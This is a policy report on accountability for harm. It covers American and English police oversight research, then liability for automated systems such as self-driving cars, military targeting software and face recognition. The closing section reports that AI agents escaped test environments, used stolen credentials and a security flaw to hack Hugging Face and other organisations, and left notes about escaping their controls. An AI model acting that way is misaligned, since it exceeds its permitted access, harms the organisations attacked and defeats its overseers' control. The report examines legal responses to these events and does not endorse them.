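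Courts appear to dismiss few civil suits because of qualified immunity, though many critics blame the doctrine when such suits fail. Under qualified immunity, an officer who violated someone's constitutional rights is not liable for damages unless the right was "clearly established" at the time, which often means that a court had already condemned very similar conduct. For *How Qualified Immunity Fails* (2017), Schwartz examined 1,183 suits in five federal districts. Officers could have raised the defence in 979 of them, and courts dismissed only 38 of those (3.9%) because of it. The doctrine may still discourage lawyers from taking cases, which would not appear in her data. Abolishing it would help some plaintiffs win, but officers would still pay very little because of indemnification.

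Civil liability is thus the form of accountability that could most easily carry over to machines, since a city could compensate a family just as easily if a police robot had fired the shot. Suing over a federal agent's actions is harder, because the civil rights statute behind most of these suits covers state and local officials, and the Supreme Court has nearly eliminated the alternative for federal ones. Families can sue the federal government instead, but the law that allows this has many exceptions.

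### Discipline and the licence to work

In Philadelphia, a board of police leaders and the civilian oversight commission decides whether a shooting broke the force's own policy, and the force may then discipline or dismiss the officer (City of Philadelphia (2026)). Discipline can be faster than prosecution. Hartford's mayor announced that he had fired Magnano in March, about two months before the manslaughter charge.

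Ordinary complaints rarely lead to punishment. When the Justice Department investigated the Chicago police, it found that the city had received more than 30,000 complaints of misconduct in five years and upheld fewer than 2% of them. The complaints ranged from rudeness to brutality, and some were surely false. But the Justice Department also found that the city had never investigated many of them, so the share upheld is a poor measure of how often officers misbehaved.

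Officers who receive a penalty can often appeal to an arbitrator, whom the force and the union usually choose together. The law professor Stephen Rushin analysed 624 decisions for *Police Arbitration* (2021). Arbitrators reduced or overturned the penalty in 52% of the cases, and ordered the force to take the officer back in 46% of dismissal cases. Some of the original penalties were probably unfair. Arbitrators also compare each penalty with earlier ones, so a chief who has been lenient for years may be unable to become stricter.

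Dismissal doesn't always end a police career, because another force may hire the officer. Ben Grunwald and John Rappaport studied 30 years of Florida records for *The Wandering Officer* (2020) and found that in an average year nearly 1,100 working officers, about 3%, had previously been fired from a police job. These officers were more likely than others to be fired. States can prevent rehiring by revoking an officer's licence, known as decertification, but their rules differ greatly, and California had no such power until a 2021 law granted it. There is no good national figure for how many unlawful killings lead to decertification.

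### England and Wales

Most police officers in England and Wales don't carry guns, and police there shoot dead only a few people a year. Campaigners therefore usually quote figures for all deaths in or after police contact, of which the charity INQUEST has counted roughly 1,900 since 1990. Many of these people died in a cell or in a car chase without any officer using force, so comparing the total with the American one would be misleading.

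By the end of 2024, one officer had been convicted of manslaughter over those deaths, and none of murder. That officer, Benjamin Monk, was sentenced to eight years in 2021 for killing Dalian Atkinson, a former footballer, whom he had shocked with a Taser and then kicked in the head. A jury acquitted Simon Harwood over the death of Ian Tomlinson, a newspaper seller he had pushed to the ground during a protest, although an inquest had already found that Tomlinson was unlawfully killed. Harwood did lose his job. Another jury acquitted Anthony Long over the shooting of Azelle Rodney, which a public inquiry had already found had no lawful justification.

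A national watchdog investigates the most serious of these cases, and a national prosecution service decides on charges, so prosecutors' dependence on the local police can't fully explain the record. The law may explain more, because an English jury must judge a defendant who claims self-defence on the facts as he honestly believed them to be, even if his belief was unreasonable. If an English jury had accepted Grayson's account of his fear, it would then have had to decide whether his shots were a reasonable response to the danger he imagined.

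Martyn Blake, a London firearms officer, shot and killed Chris Kaba through the windscreen of a car in September 2022. Police had boxed the car in because of its link to a shooting the night before, and Kaba was trying to drive out. Blake said he thought his colleagues were about to die. When prosecutors charged him with murder a year later, more than 100 London officers stopped carrying guns in protest. In October 2024 a jury acquitted him after about three hours of deliberation.

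The government responded by giving officers more protection. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included a presumption that courts would keep the names of accused firearms officers secret unless they were convicted. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2023 that an officer's mistaken belief had to be reasonable as well as honest to be a defence in disciplinary proceedings. In October 2025 ministers said they would replace that test with the more lenient criminal one. An officer who killed because of an honest but careless mistake would then have a defence in both criminal and disciplinary proceedings.

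### The routes compared

The rates below have different bases, so they show how each route works but can't be ranked or added together.

| Route | What triggers it | How often it leads to a sanction | Who bears the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prosecution, United States | A prosecutor believes she can prove a crime | About 1 officer charged per 100 fatal shootings; 43% of concluded cases end in conviction | The officer, though a union legal plan may pay his lawyers, as it did for Grayson |
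| Civil suit, United States | The victim or family sues | About 9,225 settlements or judgments for plaintiffs in 44 large forces over six years; officers paid in 0.4% | Taxpayers and insurers |
| Internal discipline, United States | A complaint or the force's own review | Fewer than 2% of complaints upheld in Chicago; arbitrators cut or cancel about half of the penalties that reach them | The officer, if the penalty survives |
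| Loss of licence, United States | Usually a dismissal or conviction, depending on the state | No reliable national rate | The officer |
| Prosecution, England and Wales | The watchdog refers a case and prosecutors expect to win | 1 manslaughter conviction from roughly 1,900 deaths of all kinds, 1990–2024 | The officer |

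## Which forms of oversight change police behaviour

An officer who has little reason to fear prison may still take more care if he is wearing a camera, if a supervisor will review any shooting, or if the county has just elected a prosecutor he doesn't know. Researchers have tested several of these forms of oversight, a few in randomised experiments, so the evidence, though nearly all American, is better than any available for armies.

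### Cameras

The first well-known experiment with body cameras took place in Rialto, California, a city of about 100,000 people with 115 sworn officers. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland's *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (2014) describes the experiment, in which police randomly assigned cameras to some patrol shifts and not others for a year. Officers used force 17 times on shifts without cameras and 8 times on shifts with them, according to Crime in America. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of evaluated programmes, reports that this difference was statistically significant but that complaints did not differ significantly.

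Twenty-five incidents are very few. If cameras made no difference and the two kinds of shift were equally common, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 8 would occur by chance about 11% of the time, according to a simple coin-toss calculation. The same officers also worked both kinds of shift, so habits they picked up with a camera could have carried over to shifts without one.

The police in Washington, DC, ran a much larger trial from 2015, randomly assigning cameras to 1,189 officers and leaving 1,035 without. Officers mostly followed their assignments, with those assigned cameras uploading about 665 videos a year each and the others 14. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, estimated that cameras led to 74 more uses of force a year per 1,000 officers. The standard error was 87, so the true effect could plausibly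 range from about 97 fewer to 245 more. Complaints didn't change detectably either.

One possible explanation is that officers without cameras behaved better because colleagues nearby had them. Officers from both groups attended about a third of calls together. But Yokum and colleagues found no change in either group after the cameras arrived, which counts against this explanation. They also looked at night-time incidents separately, in case bystanders' phones had already made officers careful during the day, and again found no effect. A more serious weakness is that the trial relied on officers' own reports of force. If cameras made officers report incidents they would previously have left out, the reports could show no change even if officers used less force.

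A camera trial at several sites in Britain and California seemed much more encouraging. Brand (2016) reported that complaints dropped by 93% from the year before, but they also dropped on shifts without cameras. According to Oregon Knowledge Bank, Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) interpreted this in *Contagious Accountability* as officers carrying their new habits into other shifts. That may be right, but a change unrelated to cameras, such as in how the forces handled complaints, could also explain a drop in both groups. Random assignment can't distinguish the two explanations.

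Use of force rose at some sites in this series of trials and fell at others. One reason may be that officers often decided when to record. In a separate 2016 analysis of ten trials, Ariel's group found that force fell by 37% where officers followed the recording protocol and rose by 71% where they used their discretion. But officers tend to switch a camera on when an encounter turns hostile, so discretion may not have caused the violence. Discretion also can't explain the result in Washington, where officers nearly always uploaded at least as many videos as they had calls. In an Australian programme listed in CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras*, cameras had negative effects on both force and complaints.

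Video can still help to convict an officer like Sean Grayson. But supervisors watch very little of the footage unless somebody complains or gets hurt, and an officer who knows this has little reason to behave differently on an ordinary day. An autonomous machine's logs could also go mostly unread unless there is a complaint or an injury.

### Federal investigations

Since 1994 the US Justice Department has been able to investigate a whole police force for a pattern of unconstitutional conduct, and it has done so more than 70 times. If it finds such a pattern, it usually negotiates a consent decree, a reform agreement that a court enforces with the help of an independent monitor.

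In *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?*, Campbell (2025) studied the investigation stage of federal oversight in Seattle. In August 2010 a Seattle officer stopped his car and, about five seconds later, shot dead John T. Williams, a Native American woodcarver who was carrying his knife and a piece of wood. The Justice Department announced an investigation in March 2011. The department ordered no changes at first, and the federal prosecutor said the aim was not to charge officers over past incidents. Officers nevertheless made 24% fewer stops during the investigation.

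Officers seem to have chosen which stops to give up. Traffic stops and stops for suspicious activity had made up 55% of the total but accounted for more than 90% of the fall. Officers also wrote arrest reports 26% longer, presumably to protect themselves. Campbell compared neighbourhoods within Seattle, and Seattle with other cities, and found no detectable rise in serious crime. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 2% or 3%. There were no complaint data for the period, so we don't know whether officers treated the people they stopped any better.

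Investigations have gone much worse elsewhere. Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer found in *Policing the Police* (2020) that when an investigation followed a viral incident of police violence, officers did less and crime rose. They attributed almost 900 extra homicides to these investigations. As Campbell notes, they also found that investigations that didn't follow a viral incident reduced crime and left the amount of policing unchanged. The contrast suggests that public outrage caused much of the rise in crime, either by making officers withdraw or by making residents less willing to work with them. But there were only a handful of viral cases, all in cities that already had serious problems, so it's hard to say how much of the increase the investigations themselves caused.

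Unlike an investigation alone, a consent decree is supposed to provide lasting supervision, but cities can be very slow to comply. Chicago's decree requires a system to alert commanders when an officer accumulates complaints or lawsuits. WTTW (2025) reported that the city had still not introduced it everywhere in December 2025. Manhattan Institute's *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working?* treats the decree as ineffective, and suggests that the city either resisted it or had already made the useful reforms. If the first explanation is correct, we can learn little from Chicago about what a decree does when a city carries it out.

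### Complaints and over-deterrence

The Los Angeles police began to investigate every complaint against an officer in 1998, after a scandal over crimes by an anti-gang unit in the Rampart division. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 7,450 in 2001. The force dismissed 113 officers in 1999 and 2000, compared with about 13 a year in the mid-1990s, so officers now had good reason to expect punishment.

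Many officers responded by avoiding police work, a practice they called "drive and wave". Prendergast (2021), in *Drive and Wave*, found that arrests per recorded crime had fallen by 40% by 2002. In November of that year, the backlog of complaints became unmanageable, and the force let commanders dismiss complaints they considered frivolous. By 2006 the arrest rate was back at its old level.

This reversal makes the study unusually persuasive. The force didn't publicise the 2002 change, so residents had no reason to react to it. The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department kept its own complaint system, and its arrest rate barely changed throughout the period, even at nine stations surrounded by areas the city force policed. Homicides rose by 49% in the city force's area between 1998 and 2002 but stayed level in the sheriff's. Prendergast is more cautious about the homicide result because homicides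 in the two areas had followed different trends beforehand.

Over-deterrence means that people avoid blame by doing less of something useful. In Prendergast's model, an officer who sees a suspect can deal with him fairly, use excessive force or drive on. Even if the officer intends to be fair, the encounter may get out of hand, or an investigator may wrongly conclude that he used too much force. He risks punishment whenever he gets out of the car, and he can avoid that risk by driving on.

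Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fair attempt at an arrest is worth 10 points to an officer, and that using excessive force adds 5 because it makes an arrest more likely. One time in ten, the encounter turns out to be the opposite of what he intended, or an investigator sees it that way. If P is the penalty he expects when he appears to have used excessive force, a fair attempt is worth 10 − 0.1P and a violent one is worth 15 − 0.9P. Driving on without attempting an arrest is worth zero.

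| Expected penalty (P) | Fair attempt | Excessive force | Driving on | What he does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 0 | Uses excessive force |
| 20 | 8 | −3 | 0 | Makes a fair attempt |
| 120 | −2 | −93 | 0 | Drives on |

In general, let b be the value of a fair attempt, g the extra value of force and a the chance that the outcome matches his intention. He behaves well only if

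g / (2a − 1) < P < b / (1 − a)

With the numbers above, P has to be between 6.25 and 100. Making mistaken findings rarer would raise the upper limit. If they happened one time in fifty instead of one in ten, the limit would rise to 500. Penalising neglect would also raise it. If the officer lost 5 points for ignoring a crime, because its victim could complain, the limit would rise from 100 to 150. Prendergast thinks Los Angeles went wrong by giving suspects much more influence over officers in its 1998 policy while doing little for victims.

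The strict policy may still have reduced violence. After the police relaxed it, use of force per crime rose by 35%. But street stops rose by 70%, so officers seem to have used force in a smaller share of encounters than before. If so, the policy had reduced force largely by reducing officers' contact with the public. That benefits people whom officers would otherwise have beaten, but not robbery victims who want an arrest.

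Officers in Chicago responded differently when two unexpected court rulings increased oversight. The police union sent its members memos about the change, but the public hardly noticed it. Ba and Rivera (2019), in *The Effect of Police Oversight on Crime and Allegations of Misconduct*, found that serious complaints fell after the memos while crime and police activity stayed the same. Since residents had no particular reason to complain less, the fall probably reflects better conduct. A later version in Rivera's *Essays on the Economics of Policing and Crime* (2023) contrasts this with a major scandal in the city, after which officers made fewer stops and used less force, but crime rose.

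The best evidence that oversight can reduce misconduct without making officers withdraw comes from complaints in one city, and it can't show whether police killed fewer people. *The Relationship between Officer Misconduct and Conviction-less Arrests* (Ba, Rim and Rivera, 2024) found that after complaint records in Chicago were made public, officers made fewer arrests that ended without charges or with a not guilty verdict. Officers with little misconduct on their records changed the most, so the worst officers may be the hardest to influence.

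The evidence is less clear on whether investigating or punishing an individual officer changes his behaviour. In Chicago, Kyle Rozema and Max Schanzenbach found strong evidence that upholding a complaint reduces the officer's later misconduct, and that desk duty or reduced effort does not explain the reduction (Invisible Institute's *Academic work citing CPDP*). *Strengthening Police Oversight* (2022), also set in Chicago, used the nearly random assignment of complaints to supervising investigators. Officers received fewer new complaints if the supervising investigator assigned to their case tended to open more investigations, but the study reports this only for the first three months. Mikdash (2023) found that internal investigations had no effect on how often officers used force or made arrests, even when the investigations ended in suspension.

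These results may be compatible. An officer may become more polite, or explain himself better, and so attract fewer complaints while using force as often as before. People may also stop complaining if they think it is pointless. Ba, Mariman and colleagues (2023), who analysed more than 25,000 allegations from three of the country's largest forces, argue that weak oversight can discourage reporting in this way.

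Weaker discipline seems to increase misconduct. Rushin found that many of 178 police union contracts restrict how investigators can question officers or require forces to destroy old disciplinary records. Dhammika Dharmapala, Richard McAdams and John Rappaport found that violent misconduct rose in Florida sheriffs' offices after the offices adopted collective bargaining agreements. Such agreements also change pay and working conditions, so the disciplinary protections may not account for all of the increase.

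### Prosecutors, damages and insurers

Few prosecutors charge officers, but officers may still care who the prosecutor is. In *Prosecutor Elections and Police Accountability*, Stashko and Garro (2021) compared police killings across 2,315 American districts before and after prosecutors' elections. Killings fell by 17% when a new prosecutor took office. Districts that replace their prosecutors may differ from those that keep them, so the researchers also compared districts where a challenger narrowly beat the incumbent with districts where the incumbent narrowly won. Killings fell by 40%, or 0.3 deaths per district per year, after a challenger won, while arrests, crime and assaults on officers didn't change.

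This is the most direct evidence that prosecution affects killings by police, and comparing close elections is a good method. But Good Authority's *When a new district attorney takes office, police kill fewer people* reports that only 157 districts had a close election. These districts averaged fewer than one police killing a year each, so a few deaths could change the estimate considerably.

The effect is also much larger than the expected-sanction model predicts. If a new prosecutor doubled the chance of charges from 2% to 4%, an officer who killed someone would still have a 96% chance of escaping them. In the Good Authority article, Stashko says she doesn't think officers calculate these odds in a split second. She suggests they may become more cautious because they no longer know the prosecutor or can't predict what the new one will do. Killings fell under new Republican prosecutors as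 well as new Democratic ones, so a reforming agenda can't be the whole explanation. But the effect was no larger where the defeated prosecutor had served longer, which is a little surprising if familiarity with the police was the problem.

There is much less causal evidence on damages. Since officers pay almost nothing themselves, a verdict can affect them mainly if it leads the city to change its rules or supervision. A large city can pay for lawsuits out of taxes for years without doing either. Smaller cities often buy insurance, and *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (Rappaport, 2017) describes how insurers press them to improve training and rewrite policies on force. A few towns have closed their police forces after losing cover. Insurers have a strong interest in reducing claims, but Rappaport relied largely on interviews, which can't establish how much violence insurers prevent.

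### Rules about when to shoot

In August 1972 New York's police department restricted when its officers could fire their guns and created a procedure for reviewing shootings. Fyfe (1978) studied the effects in *Administrative Interventions Upon Police Shooting Discretion*. Shootings of fleeing suspects fell by 75%, according to The New York Times' *Not-So-Trigger-Happy New York City Police Officers*.

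Philadelphia, by contrast, repealed its restrictive policy in 1974, and police shootings rose substantially. They fell again after the city adopted a new policy in 1980 that allowed deadly force only to defend life when there was no alternative (White, 2001, *Limiting deadly force and police shootings*). Changes in both directions are stronger evidence of the policy's effect than a single decline, because a long-term fall in violence could not explain the rise after the repeal. But politics might explain some of the change. Frank Rizzo, a former police commissioner known for his toughness, was mayor from 1972 until January 1980, and officers may have responded to his attitude as much as to the written policy.

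After a Memphis officer shot an unarmed teenager running from a burglary, the Supreme Court ruled in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) that police nationwide could not kill unarmed, non-violent suspects merely to stop them from escaping. *The Influence of the Garner Decision on Police Use of Deadly Force* (Tennenbaum, 1994) found that homicides by police then fell by about 16%, or 60 a year. The fall was larger in states whose laws the ruling made unconstitutional, as one would expect if the ruling caused it.

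There are two reasons for caution. Official counts of police killings were poor, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics later estimated that they had missed about half of fatal police shootings between 2003 and 2011. It is also unclear how the ruling could have changed what officers did. Nearly 70% of big-city forces told researchers that they didn't need to change their policies, and only four of the 23 affected states rewrote their laws. Police chiefs probably had more influence than legislators, but many had acted before the ruling.

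A rule can also require officers to explain what they have done. Jay Jennings and Meghan Rubado found that police departments with stricter requirements for reporting the use of force had fewer officer-involved shootings, as Stashko and Garro note. In Dallas, police shootings fell gradually and stayed lower after the city began to require a report whenever an officer pointed a gun at someone. Officers can usually avoid this paperwork by not pointing their guns, which is the rule's aim. If they had to write a report for every conversation with a resident, they might talk to residents less.

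Since March 2022, Los Angeles police officers have had to state their reasons on camera before using a minor traffic violation as a pretext to look for a more serious crime. Those who don't are retrained, and then face increasingly severe discipline. Minor violations had accounted for 25% of stops of Black drivers, and the share fell by ten percentage points within months (Los Angeles Times' *Minor traffic stops plummet in months after LAPD policy change* (2022)). Catalyst California's *Stop the Stops* (2026) calls the policy weak and reports that racial profiling continues. Both can be true, since officers may make fewer of these stops and still choose unfairly whom to stop.

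### Rules or punishment?

This ranking reflects how good the evidence is that each form of oversight reduces force or misconduct. It involves some judgement, particularly when weighing weak studies that agree against a single stronger one.

| | Form of oversight | Evidence | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Strict shooting rules with reviews | Fewer shootings in several places | Mostly before-and-after comparisons |
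| 2 | Quiet increases in oversight, such as opening complaint records | Fewer complaints in Chicago, with no loss of activity | One city, and no measure of deaths |
| 3 | A new prosecutor | Fewer killings | One study with few deaths per district |
| 4 | Federal investigations | Clear changes in activity, unclear ones in misconduct | Results depend heavily on the city and the scandal |
| 5 | Punishing individual officers | Conflicting | Complaints and force may change differently |
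| 6 | Damages and insurance | Mostly descriptive | Almost no causal tests |
| 7 | Cameras alone | No detectable effect in the largest trial | Other sites had different results |

Researchers have tested cameras more rigorously than the other forms of oversight, but cameras rank last because the best test found no benefit. Civilian review boards can't be ranked because there is too little good evidence about them, and *Police Reform from the Top Down* (2024) calls their effectiveness "an open empirical question".

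Clear rules probably do more than punishment alone, and Prendergast's model suggests why. An officer under a vague standard of reasonableness can't be sure how an investigator will judge an honest decision, so a severe penalty may lead him to avoid the encounter out of fear. If the rule is that he must not shoot at someone who is running away, both he and the investigator can easily tell whether he is complying. Investigators then make fewer mistaken findings, and the force can impose a serious penalty without making careful officers afraid to do their jobs.

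But none of these studies shows that a rule works without enforcement. The police chiefs' association IACP points out that New York's 1972 reform also required the department to investigate every shot and discipline officers who broke the guidelines. By the end of 1975 the department had reviewed 160 fatal shootings and found fault in 16.6% of them, or about one in six. It retrained, disciplined, transferred or arrested the officers, or sent them for psychological treatment. Most of these consequences were far milder than prison, but a New York officer who killed someone could expect an investigation. Today about one American officer in a hundred faces charges after a fatal shooting.

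## Who has been held responsible for harm by automated systems

People have died in fully or partly self-driving cars since 2016, so courts have had more time to assign blame for these deaths than for harm caused by AI agents or by software that proposes targets.

### The person behind the wheel

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Uber paid Rafaela Vasquez to sit at the wheel and take over when necessary, but she was distracted by her phone, which was playing a talent show. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents but can't punish anyone, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software kept reclassifying her, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted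 emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. A few months earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

The board gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety culture and poor supervision among the contributing factors. Eight months earlier, prosecutors had announced that they saw no basis for charging the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge gave her three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, for an undisclosed sum.

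The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of outcome a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the system and its maker. Elish drew partly on aviation, where investigators and the public kept holding pilots responsible as automated systems took over more control of flights. The international lawyer Marta Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites Elish and sees the same tendency in some cases involving self-driving cars.

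The idea only partly fits Vasquez. She had a brake pedal, and the board thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen it. But people are bad at watching a machine they almost never have to correct, and Uber had chosen to rely on one person doing this for hours. It seems fair that prosecutors charged her, but much less fair that only she faced a criminal penalty.

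Los Angeles prosecutors brought what was probably the first American felony case against a driver using Autopilot. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to supervise. In December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway at 74 mph, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. The charging documents did not mention Autopilot. Riad pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter, and the court gave him two years' probation and ordered him to pay about $23,000 in restitution. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla.

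### When a jury can divide the blame

A civil jury can split responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer, as one in Miami did in August 2025. In April 2019, George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Tesla went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

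Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jury decided Tesla's design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive, and Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

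Tesla may still pay much less, or nothing. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the Chamber has urged the court to throw the verdict out. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the judgment reversed, or at least the punitive damages cut to three times the compensation. Punitive damages would then be about $128 million if the court counts only the $42.6 million as compensation.

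The Benavides case also shows that holding a company responsible can depend on who has the records. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it did not have key data from the crash, until an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from a chip in the car. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything, but few victims could afford an expert to recover data that a company says it does not have.

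In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024, Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The fine was for misleading the regulators and not for how the car drove, much as federal prosecutors charged the immigration officer in Minneapolis with lying and not with the shooting.

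### Twenty seconds per target

The people who check the output of a military system may have much less control than a driver does. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published an investigation of the Israeli army's Lavender software. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. Frequently changing phone numbers could raise a person's rating. According to the officers, the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the identifications were wrong, and used the software anyway.

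Bo quotes one officer who said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he would spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. At this pace, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If a tenth of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people on the list were not militants, and this check would have caught only the women among them.

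The Israeli army denies using AI to identify militants. It describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources, and says analysts must independently verify every target. Outsiders can't inspect the software or the records of the checks, so the contrary account rests on anonymous witnesses. Their testimony reflects badly on their own conduct, which is some reason to believe them.

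If the account is right, the officer with 20 seconds is an obvious candidate to become a moral crumple zone. The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, whom Bo cites, calls a mistake like the officer's a forced error, because earlier decisions in the system made it inevitable that someone would make it. The commanders who accepted the error rate and decided how much checking was enough had far more control than the officer. They may also have been reckless, because they knew of a substantial risk and had time to think about it.

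Bo wrote in May 2025 that nobody had yet been prosecuted for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or AI targeting systems. She expects future cases to mostly concern failures to supervise, since supervision is people's main remaining job with these systems. She worries that courts will blame operators who had little control, or accept that nobody is responsible.

An older case came closer to the second outcome. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both airmen, after its software classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. A British inquiry found that the battery's crew had followed their rules. It attributed the deaths to other causes, including the criteria the software used to recognise missiles and training that had not prepared the crew for false alarms. The inquiry was probably fairer to the crew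 than a trial would have been, but it did not identify anyone as responsible for the deaths.

Less evidence is available about strikes in 2026. Early accounts of the investigation into the attack on the school in Minab blame outdated intelligence, which could have misled either an analyst or a program, so they neither establish nor rule out that AI helped select the school. The Pentagon developed an AI assistant for civilian protection work, but that doesn't show whether planners used AI to choose this target.

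### Arrests after a false match

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. They suspected him of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. The state police had run a blurry image from the shop's security video through face-recognition software, which returned Williams's old driving licence photo as a possible match. A detective then put the photo in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who picked Williams.

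The contractor had seen the theft only on video. Her choice added almost no evidence beyond the software's match, because she was comparing the same photo with the same poor image. Such a line-up can mislead even an eyewitness, since the software selects people who resemble the suspect.

Detroit police made a similar mistake three years later, in February 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a false match. She was eight months pregnant, and the victim had not described a pregnant woman. The police chief blamed poor investigative work rather than the software. He had an interest in defending a tool his force used, but he also had a point, because a detective has hours or days to look for other evidence, while the officer checking names from Lavender reportedly had seconds.

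The city settled with Williams in June 2024. It paid him $300,000 and agreed that police would no longer arrest people based on face recognition alone, or on a line-up that directly followed a match. It also agreed to train officers and to review its use of the technology in cases going back to 2017. A court can enforce the agreement for four years. The companies that made the software paid nothing towards the settlement. The city paid, as cities do in most suits against American police.

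The most valuable part of the Detroit agreement may be that it can be enforced. *The Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that 15 American police forces had arrested people identified by face recognition, without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases, this broke the forces' own rules. We don't know how many wrongful arrests Detroit's new rules have prevented. Only about a dozen such arrests have become public nationally, and defendants often never learn that the police used the software.

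### Agents that escaped from their tests

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped from an isolated testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. Anthropic said that its model Claude had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

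By 4 August, 15 US state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the Hugging Face breach, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). A demand to preserve records is only a first step, as Britain's military police learned with the special forces server. Alabama's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry and called decisions by the company's leaders "reckless" (Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

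The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed the subpoenas in October but declined to comment further on its investigation, which began in the summer.

California has gone furthest, suing OpenAI on 16 November for allegedly creating a public nuisance and misleading people about the safety of its testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models during experiments, missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. According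 to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

This theory avoids the problem that troubled Matthias. California doesn't have to show that anyone at OpenAI controlled what the agents did that week. It says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" once the company had decided to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, and people made that decision. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue, but it is an awkward defence, because OpenAI could foresee a danger that every lab knows about.

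California is seeking an injunction, OpenAI's profits from the alleged practices, and $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). If a judge counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalty would be $200,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If the judge instead counted one for each misled customer, the penalty could be enormous. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than either penalty.

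The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with published material and redacted documents. OpenAI says it has released detailed technical and independent reports and will keep working with the attorney general. No judge has ruled on this yet, but California's difficulty resembles that of the military police, who relied on the units they were investigating for much of their evidence.

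### Would hacking law reach the company?

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the summer's events would read like an indictment with a confession attached if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". But that substitution also changes how the law applies. Prosecutors using the main federal hacking statute must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic told an agent to break into anything. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not bring such a charge under current law.

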